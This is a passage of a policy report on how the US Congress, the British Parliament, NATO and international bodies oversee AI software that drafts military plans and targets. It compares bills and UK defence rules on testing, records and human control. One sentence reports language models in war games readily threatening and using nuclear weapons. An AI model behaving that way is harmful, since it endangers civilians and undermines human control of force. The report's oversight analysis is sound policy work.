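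Congress can also make auditors' recommendations mandatory. The same bill would require the Pentagon to carry out GAO's recommendations on war games in the Indo-Pacific and the Inspector General's on the welfare of military dogs. Congress could do the same for GAO's open recommendations on AI.

Secrecy limits all of these oversight tools. The Pentagon can put the most useful part of a report in a classified annex. A senator who reads in the annex that planning software recommended badly flawed attacks can ask about them in a closed session, but cannot raise them at a public hearing or show them to an outside expert.

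Congress also has few people who can assess the software. It stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has since relied mostly on GAO, the Congressional Research Service and committee staff, who also cover ships, pay and housing. If the Pentagon told a committee that 97 percent of a tool's plans were viable, a staff member would need to know to ask how many plans there were and who had judged them.

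### The 2026 hearings

The witnesses at one House session in 2026 were Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering; Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit; and Cameron Stanley, then the chief digital and AI officer. Their offices build or buy much of the software. West's unit runs Thunderforge, and Stanley's office led Agent Network. They were well placed to explain the Pentagon's plans, but people who run a programme are seldom the best source on its faults. A tester, or an officer who had rejected the software's plans in an exercise, could have told members more about the faults.

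Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September were more critical, telling Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A person who cannot confirm a target before the next one arrives is approving it on trust. The Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry into the Minab school strike, so the public could not compare the witnesses' warning with its findings.

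*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), since published in the online law and policy journal *Just Security*, suggests what members should ask, with a focus on the use of AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. On planning software, members could start with the questions an auditor would ask, then ask when somebody last tested the version in use, how many of its plans commanders rejected last year, and how many approved plans turned out to have a serious flaw.

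Officials could probably answer most of these questions in public, at least in general terms, without revealing any actual plan. A refusal would also be informative. If the Pentagon does not know how many plans commanders reject, it has no good way to tell whether their approval works as a check.

### What the law for fiscal 2026 requires

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, a guide for contractors, notes that the act addresses AI governance by creating groups to write frameworks, standards and strategies. Two of these groups are relevant to systems that generate courses of action.

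Section 1533 creates a team from across the Pentagon to assess and oversee AI models. The Pentagon had until 1 June 2026 to set it up, and the team has until 1 June 2027 to produce a standard way of assessing models. Because the section covers models rather than weapons, it could apply to the model inside a planning tool. But the tool's prompt, map data, simulator and weights can also ruin a plan, so a tool whose model passed the assessment could still recommend sending tanks over a weak bridge. The Pentagon also aims to use new commercial models within 30 days of release, so a headquarters could change models several times before the standard exists.

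Section 1535 creates a steering committee on the future of AI, which must be set up by 1 April 2026 and report by 31 January 2027. According to the bill text quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), the committee must write policy for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", including artificial general intelligence, which could match people at any mental task. Read strictly, this excludes the tools that already draft courses of action. But a model released in late 2026 may well be more advanced than anything that existed when Congress wrote those words, so the committee could reasonably decide to look at current planning tools as well.

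The act also requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon. Earlier laws require notice within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09, and regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements let the committees follow decisions that the Pentagon does not announce. They give the committees little information about planning software, which does not need the senior review and therefore needs no waiver.

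It is too early to judge the two groups by their results, since neither the assessment standard nor the steering committee's report is due yet. Setting up a group also proves little, as the Pentagon's Responsible AI council went months without meeting.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using, refused to remove contract terms that prohibited using it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of people in the United States.

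The Pentagon responded with an ultimatum, threatening to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). It then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's actions in February and March "unprecedented" in their coercion of a prominent American technology company.

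The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide how the armed forces could use a tool they had bought, especially since another supplier might decide differently. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to kill without human involvement, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do.

Both arguments are reasons for Congress to set the limits. If suppliers must accept any lawful use, the only firm limits are those in the law. It is also odd for a limit important enough to fight over in one contract to depend on which company wins the next. The Arms Control Association links the wave of bills to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, and lists the dispute among those changes.

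The dispute may also have narrowed the debate, because neither of the two contested uses was planning. As long as a person made the decision, Anthropic's terms did not prevent a commander from asking Claude to rank three possible attacks, or an analyst from using it to prioritise targets, as press reports say happened in Maven. Bills based on the two contested uses were therefore likely to leave out most uses of AI to generate options.

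### The senators' bills

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June that would ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons. The ban could cover software that generates options, but only for nuclear strikes. The committee's bill bans AI only for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Under that rule, software could still draft a ranked list of cities and bases to strike, and the president would then make the decision. The difference between the two bans is large, given how readily language models threatened and used nuclear weapons in Payne's war games.

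Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each proposed rules on autonomous weapons or military AI. Senator Mark Kelly wrote another bill with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Arms Control Association says the committee's text has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. The association mentions no provision on planning software in the Schiff, Slotkin or Kelly bills.

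Kelly had more success than the others. The committee's text includes large parts of the Kelly bill, and Cronkite News, an Arizona news outlet, credits Kelly with a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. The main model, however, was a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, two days before the committee finished its draft of the defence bill. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and the Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed text into the draft.

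### Two committee texts compared

The House committee's text covers a lot of software and leaves most of the rules to the Pentagon, while the Senate committee's text covers less software and sets the rules in detail.

| Subject | House committee text | Senate committee text, section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Orders the Pentagon to revise its directive | Writes the requirements into permanent law |
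| Software covered | AI that influences decisions on the use of force, including planning | Lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting |
| Human responsibility | Left largely to the Pentagon | Commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Intervention | Left largely to the Pentagon | Operators can supervise and stop the use of force, where practicable |
| Records | Left largely to the Pentagon | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions |
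| Testing | Left largely to the Pentagon | Realistic tests under the operational testing director |
| Incidents | Separate reporting programme in a subcommittee draft | Central repository that includes near misses |

The House text covers AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force", as quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Its examples include operational planning and weaponeering, or choosing weapons for a target. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change" and says planners in the Iran war asked AI to decide what to attack and with what, as well as how to carry out a strike.

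The same evening's output from the river brigade's software shows how differently the two texts would work.

| Output | House committee text | Senate section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Resupply schedule | Probably not | No |
| Scheme of manoeuvre | Yes | No |
| Ranked target list with weapons assigned | Yes | Yes, if it helps to validate targets or plan the attack on them |
| Complete plan sent to armed drones | Yes | Yes |

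The Senate text would therefore cover the Maven function that Stanley described in March, in which the software proposed a direction of attack and munitions for each strike. It would not cover a plan to send a battalion through a town, even though that plan could lead to more deaths than any one strike.

The Senate text has a less obvious gap earlier in the targeting process. It lists software that supports validating a target, deciding to engage it, acquiring it, and making the calculations for the attack. It does not list software that first suggests a building as a possible target, so a developer whose software has no part in the later steps could argue that the section does not apply. Yet a wrong suggestion can pass through every later step, particularly if the people validating it use the same outdated record the software used.

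### How the Senate text would work

Section 1647 begins by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, with appropriate human oversight. Its central phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", means that a commander or operator can understand the situation in which a weapon operates, supervise and stop its use of force, and ensure that it follows the law. This is more concrete than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it requires only that people be able to do these things, so a commander who could have studied a target for an hour but approved it in ten seconds would meet the definition.

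The requirements on intervention and records apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and the one on stopping a weapon applies only "when appropriate given system design". The second phrase is weaker because a developer could design a system that nobody can stop and then cite that design as the reason the requirement doesn't apply.

The duty to keep records would have helped the investigator of the river brigade's attack on the clinic. The brigade would have had to record what data led to the target, the logic of the selection and what each operator did, in enough detail for a later review. A log that did not show who or what added building 12 would probably not have been enough. But the section does not mention plans the software discarded, so the investigator might still not have learned whether one of them would have spared the clinic.

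The reviews resemble those in the current directive, but a change in who conducts them could weaken them. The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the defense secretary picks, would do the review and only consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for policy, who takes part today, would have no required role. The under secretary for research and engineering would also supervise the AI office that builds and buys much of the software under review.

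An approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". This is sensible for a missile, but whether it is sensible for a product built around a language model depends on whether a new model counts as substantially similar. If the Pentagon replaced the model every month and treated each new one as a variant, a single approval could cover 36 models. Other parts of the section call for further testing after changes, but the operational testing director decides much of what is required.

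The director would have to make sure that every covered system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, whatever route the Pentagon used to buy it. This would address the office staff's fear that the armed services could avoid tests by using a fast-track route. It would also add a lot of work for an office that has lost more than half of its civilian staff. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. With too few testers, the office could end up just approving the supplier's own results.

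The incident repository may be the most useful provision for judging whether human approval works. The Pentagon would have to collect failures, odd behaviour and near misses, including cases where AI selected a target against the commander's intent and nobody fired. An example would be a brigade's software proposing to shell a clinic and a sergeant removing it from the list. Such cases probably go unrecorded at present because no strike took place.

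The number of near misses is hard to interpret without the total number of targets the software proposed, which the section does not expressly require the Pentagon to record. Forty near misses in a month would be alarming if the software had proposed 400 targets, but much less so if it had proposed 40,000. The count also depends on people being willing to report. The Senate text uses aviation safety reporting as its model and requires a way for operators to raise concerns without reprisal. But American pilots send their confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, while military operators would report to the same department that decides on their promotions.

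Two clauses could undo much of the rest of the section. The first exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", but another subsection expressly applies the rules to AI used in lethal targeting. Targeting software that is separate from any weapon fits both descriptions. The committee presumably meant to cover it, since the targeting subsection would otherwise have little effect on software, but a Pentagon lawyer could argue the opposite. Under the second clause, nothing in the section prevents rapid deployment of AI in a crisis, conflict or war. Commanders do need some freedom in an emergency, but the strikes in Iran took place in a war, so a broad reading of this clause would suspend the rules when the software is being used to choose real targets.

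### Provisions that reach planning from another direction

Some of the Senate bill's lesser-known sections would affect courses of action more than section 1647 does.

Section 1649 orders a study of how AI affects soldiers' skills. The section grew out of a bill by Kelly and the Republican Senator Tom Cotton. Its definition of AI-enabled systems includes decision support tools. Researchers would measure how people perform before they start using AI, while they use it and after they lose access to it. They would also examine whether people rely too much on AI, place too much confidence in its output or lose trust in their own judgment. The Pentagon could use the study to compare how officers choose between whole battle plans with and without the help of software, an experiment missing from the research on automation bias.

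The study must start by 1 August 2027, and the first report is due a year after the bill becomes law. If the president signed the bill in December 2026 and researchers started on the last permitted day, they would have only about four and a half months before the first report was due. A longer study, due after three years, could show whether officers who have used planning software for a long time can still draft a plan when the network fails.

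Section 1650 would require suppliers to cite sources for their AI's output. It covers any AI that the Pentagon uses to generate or summarise information in text or images, which appears to include a written course of action with a map. One of its main purposes is to flag foreign propaganda, but the citations could also reveal old data. If the top plan cited a May 2024 building record to identify an enemy command post, the commander would have reason to ask for a newer one. The citations would not explain why the software preferred one plan to another.

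Section 1634 would require large AI contractors to report security incidents, such as the theft or manipulation of a model. The defense secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a separate bill with the same combination of required reports and voluntary guidance for these companies. Under either measure, Congress could learn quickly that somebody had tampered with a planning model, but a model's poor performance, for example at planning river crossings, would probably not count as an incident. The programme in the House Armed Services cyber subcommittee's draft might be broader, since it would track and fix AI incidents as well as vulnerabilities.

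### The arguments for and against

Supporters want limits written into law because the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite its directives. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress asks Congress to use the fiscal 2027 act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

Support for congressional oversight extends beyond critics of the Pentagon. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He also gave the main argument for restraint, that controls should not hold AI back so much that the armed forces miss opportunities. He sees the difficulty in loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. Congress passes one defence act a year, and planning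 tools can change far more in that time than hardware such as tanks. The Senate committee seems to share this concern, because its text describes the new rules as temporary.

The House wording is broad enough to cover both an AI weather forecast that predicts fog at a crossing and software that picks the crossing. Opponents could also object that giving both the same review would be absurd, but the House text directs the Pentagon to write guidelines for these systems, which can be light for a weather forecast and strict for a ranked list of attacks. The bigger weakness is that the House approach relies on the Pentagon to write strict rules when the department's own strategy treats moving too slowly as the greater risk.

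The Pentagon missed its own deadlines for AI policies by years, which suggests that it will not regulate planning software promptly unless someone makes it. But it missed them partly because it lacked staff, and a new law would not supply them. Combining the House's scope with the Senate's duties on records, testing and incidents would do the most to improve oversight of software that generates options, provided that Congress also paid for the testers.

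### The compromise bill of December 2026

The House bill was introduced on 13 May (Bill Sponsor, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee approved it in early June after debates, including over the Iran war, that Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) describes as politically charged. The Senate committee also finished its bill in June. The full House passed its bill on 22 July. Negotiators then combined it with the Senate committee's version, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December.

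On that date the compromise was still a bill. The print of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) had a blank space for its number. Both chambers had to pass identical text before the president could sign it. Last year these steps took less than two weeks.

In the negotiators' compromise, Section 212 covers the deputy directors of operational testing and the availability of the office's annual reports. Lawmakers had complained a few months earlier that those reports had disappeared from the office's website. Section 218 keeps a Senate committee proposal on an alternative route for testing designated programmes. The Senate committee had also put two limits on the under secretary's travel money in the title on research and testing, but they are no longer in that title.

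Neither the House language on operational planning nor the Senate's section 1647 appears in those first two titles. Their absence is weak evidence that the negotiators dropped them, because the Senate committee had placed its AI rules in Title XVI and the House subcommittee had placed its incident programme in Title XV. Committee approval in June also does not show that a provision survived until December. Negotiators can keep a rule, soften it, or replace it with a request for a briefing in the explanatory statement that accompanies the bill. A rule on planning software in the act would bind the Pentagon, while compliance with a request in the statement would depend mostly on the Pentagon's goodwill.

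## Parliaments and international bodies outside the United States

The British Parliament oversees military AI mainly through committees, which question ministers and experts and then publish recommendations. The government replies but does not have to accept them. Parliament does not pass a yearly defence policy act, as the US Congress does. Two committees have reported on military AI since 2023, but neither focused mainly on software that recommends courses of action. The Ministry of Defence's internal rules do explicitly cover such software.

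### What the Lords and the Commons examined

The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. The committee wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. It also asked the government to define these weapons. The committee's own definition of "fully" autonomous weapons was close to the Pentagon's, and it defined "partially" autonomous weapons as having some autonomy in functions such as identification or classification. The second definition might have covered targeting software inside a weapon system, but not a program that recommends where a brigade should cross a river.

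The government refused to adopt any definition. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) argued that others would treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty ban, and that the law of war already prohibits the behaviour the committee feared. The refusal may not matter much for planning software. In the United States, most planning software falls outside Directive 3000.09 because the directive is limited to "weapon systems".

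The government agreed that "accountability for military effects can never be delegated to a machine", which is broad enough to include the effects of a bad plan. But most of the detail in its reply concerns weapons. A passage on training mentions one planning tool, a machine-learning engine meant to speed up planning and decisions, which soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried in Estonia in 2021. The ministry gave this as an example of involving users early but did not report how good the results were.

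In *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, a response to the inquiry, Breeze (2023) argued that AI can strain the law of war even when it only informs targeting decisions.

The Commons Defence Committee followed with *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* on 10 January 2025. Emma Lewell-Buck, a member of the committee, presented the report to the House three days later. Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025) records her saying that the report did not focus on ethical questions because the Lords had already examined them. Computer Weekly reported that the committee found a mismatch between "rhetoric and reality" in Britain's AI capabilities. The committee pointed to the war in Ukraine, where AI helps to analyse intelligence and identify targets. It published the government's reply on 4 April as *Government response to Developing AI capacity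 and expertise in UK Defence* (2025).

The Lords concentrated on weapons, and the Commons committee left questions of human control to the Lords, so neither inquiry focused on decision support.

In autumn 2026, committees returned to AI with broader concerns. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives civilian examples, such as facial recognition and the profiling of prisoners. Its complaint that AI developers are too free to pass liability on to their customers could apply equally when the customer is an army. In October, the business committee opened an inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It began by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and will look at how companies test their models and report incidents. That could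 be useful for overseeing military planning tools built on the same models, but it would not show whether the tools give commanders good advice.

### The ministry's rules for dependable AI

The British rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). Its first part, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), lists "Course of Action (COA) development" among the uses it covers, along with logistics planning and software that allocates tasks. An AI system that drafts a brigade's resupply schedule or scheme of manoeuvre would therefore be in scope, even if it doesn't select targets.

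Common office tools are out of scope when what they produce carries little risk. That exception would not cover an officer who asked an office chatbot for three ways to cross a river, because a wrong answer could kill people, but enforcing this limit depends on someone noticing the use.

Each large defence organisation, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure it has proper checks. Project managers must tell this officer about medium- and high-risk projects. When software moves from developers to users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. The ministry also requires an analysis of how people and software divide the work, partly to ensure there is "no accountability gap".

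Who approves a use of AI depends on its ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole ministry, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

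The rating measures the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This is a problem for planning software because its main safeguard is usually the commander's approval, which can't be assumed to work. Suppose 20 of the 200 plans a tool drafts each year have a serious flaw. If the assessors assume that commanders catch 18 of these, they will expect only two to go ahead and may rate the risk as moderate. If commanders catch only half, ten go ahead. The optimistic assumption could also leave the decision with more junior officials, who may find it harder to insist on better evidence.

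Two other provisions could give the commander grounds to refuse a plan. Under the first, staff should identify other sources of information when AI gives advice. Under the second, an expert should check the output when AI supports an important or risky decision. The ministry uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice that staff apply as far as possible. Both provisions use "should", so a headquarters short of time may be able to skip them.

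The ministry suggests that when AI replaces human planning, the risk of failure should be no greater than before. This standard is sensible if people plan well. In the US Air Force's third DASH experiment, however, only 48 percent of the plans that people made under time pressure were viable, so software could meet the standard even if more than half of its plans were not viable.

The record-keeping rules would help an investigator with some questions about the attack on the clinic:

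- Staff must state on a product, such as a written plan, that they used AI to make it.
- They must record where the data came from, up to the point where it enters the AI.
- Senior leaders must keep evidence of their decisions about ethical risk.
- Developers should document and justify the performance measures they used to optimise the design. This could reveal, for instance, that a planner's score had no term for civilian deaths.

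The directive does not expressly require a log of the plans the software showed, dropped or changed. An investigator could learn that the building data dated from May 2024, but perhaps not who or what added building 12. The ministry also accepts that individual AI decisions may be impossible to explain, and relies instead on tests of overall performance. These tests can show that a tool mislabels 3 percent of buildings, but not why it mislabelled the clinic.

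### How the British rules work in practice

The ministry called the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" when issuing it, because many of the supporting tools were still unfinished. A year later, in October 2025, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described the work as being at "a formative stage". Seventeen organisations had appointed a responsible officer, and over half had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. The biggest problem in all of their annual statements was a shortage of qualified people.

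The responsible officers do not test or certify systems, or control how units use them. An officer can therefore confirm that the Army has a testing process without knowing whether anyone has tested a particular planning tool on river crossings.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking the risk ratings. In July 2025, *Supporting Resources*, part of a set of ethics materials created with the ministry's research laboratory, listed the second part of JSP 936, the risk assessment toolkit, as unavailable to the public. Without it, outsiders can see who approves a severe risk but not the criteria for rating a risk as severe.

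The UK Ministry of Defence admitted, in answer to a freedom of information request, that it does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). Individual staff have to verify what the AI produces. Policy documents are not battle plans, and the ministry may have produced some of them with office tools that the directive does not cover. But an auditor checking how often staff rely on AI for written work would have no central record to start from.

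British forces will soon have more of this software. *Killing By Code*, by the anti-drone campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes the ministry's aim for its ASGARD system to provide "rapid targeting and decision-support to personnel". RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* describes a larger project that would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. They note that the new government has just signed two partnerships on military AI. The one with Ukraine lets Britain train its systems on battlefield data. The other is with the United States, whose technology Britain already depends on.

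On paper, the British rules suit planning software better than the American directive does.

| Subject | Britain, JSP 936 | United States, Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | In scope by name | Mostly out of scope unless it is part of a weapon system |
| Trigger for senior approval | Ethical risk rating | An autonomous weapon without an exemption or waiver |
| Senior approval | The second permanent under secretary or a minister for the highest risks | Three senior officials, before development and before fielding |
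| Legal status | Internal policy | Internal policy |

The American system has produced more independent evidence than the British one about how such rules work. GAO, an outside auditor, surveyed ten Pentagon organisations and published some unflattering answers. In Britain, the organisations report on themselves to a senior official in the same ministry, which publishes a summary. Both countries have too few qualified people, and each department can rewrite its rules without a vote in the legislature. Britain's ministry has promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years.

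### NATO's version of Maven

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025. The system is for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a notice from the alliance's communications agency. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that NATO did not disclose the price. By August, NATO had deployed the system across the command. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO's largest exercises, was training some of its staff to use it.

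NATO's AI warfighting platform supports planning and targeting, according to The Defense Post's *NATO Finalizes Rapid Procurement of AI Warfighting Platform*. A Pentagon official has said that the American version generates courses of action, but this does not show that NATO's version does so or that NATO staffs use it for that purpose. NATO may still be learning about its version's capabilities. Janes quotes Vice Admiral Morley as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". Morley wanted AI to improve decisions under clear constraints.

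It is less clear who can examine how NATO uses Maven. One candidate is the alliance's own Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when Britain published JSP 936. Certification would be evidence about how Palantir had built and tested Maven, but not about how many of Maven's recommendations a headquarters had rejected, or why.

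National rules are another route to oversight. Under JSP 936, British forces that use foreign AI must satisfy themselves that it meets British policy, and the Ministry of Defence promises to apply its legal and ethical framework abroad. This should cover a British unit that runs Maven itself. But if a NATO headquarters uses Maven to plan an operation and then orders a British brigade to cross a river, the brigade may never open the software, so it is debatable whether Britain is "using" it.

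If the crossing failed, members of Parliament could question the defence secretary about the brigade's decisions. But the records of how the plan was developed might be at the NATO headquarters, mixed with other countries' secrets. Allies could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand that any country whose forces carry out a plan can see the records of how it was developed.

### International law, resolutions and summits

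The main binding international rules for decision support are the general laws of war, which apply to an attack whether a staff officer or a computer proposed it. Britain also has a legal duty to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Under the ICRC's interpretation, that duty would cover much planning software, but that interpretation does not bind states.

The United Nations has discussed military uses of AI beyond weapons. UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), a ministerial answer of 20 October, records that Britain co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI in the military domain and contributed to the secretary-general's report that followed. Further UN talks aim to build a shared understanding of the risks and find practical ways to reduce them. Planning software falls within that subject, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. The member of Parliament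 had asked about cooperation to "regulate" military AI, and the minister listed discussions and policy work but no binding rule.

Britain also supports the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, with high-level representatives from 100 countries, according to the Ministry of Defence. Declarations from such summits are political commitments, which no court can enforce.

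A separate UN group deals with lethal autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its mandate is to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The Lords committee called for a swift agreement, while the government maintained that existing law regulates these weapons effectively. Even a strict treaty might do little about planning software if it covered only weapons that attack without further human intervention.

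| Source of rules | Does it cover planning software? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Yes, when people act on its advice | Yes |
| Duty to review new means and methods of warfare | Disputed | Yes, for parties to Additional Protocol I |
| UN resolution on military AI | Yes, as part of a broad subject | No |
| REAIM summits | Yes, as part of a broad subject | No |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Probably not | Only if they lead to a treaty |

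Legally binding rules apply mainly to attacks, while most of what could prevent a mistaken one, such as testing and record-keeping, still depends on national policy. A government that endorses a summit declaration and then gives its commanders untested planning software breaks a political promise. If the commanders rely on that software to attack a clinic when a feasible check would have identified the building, the government also breaks the law.
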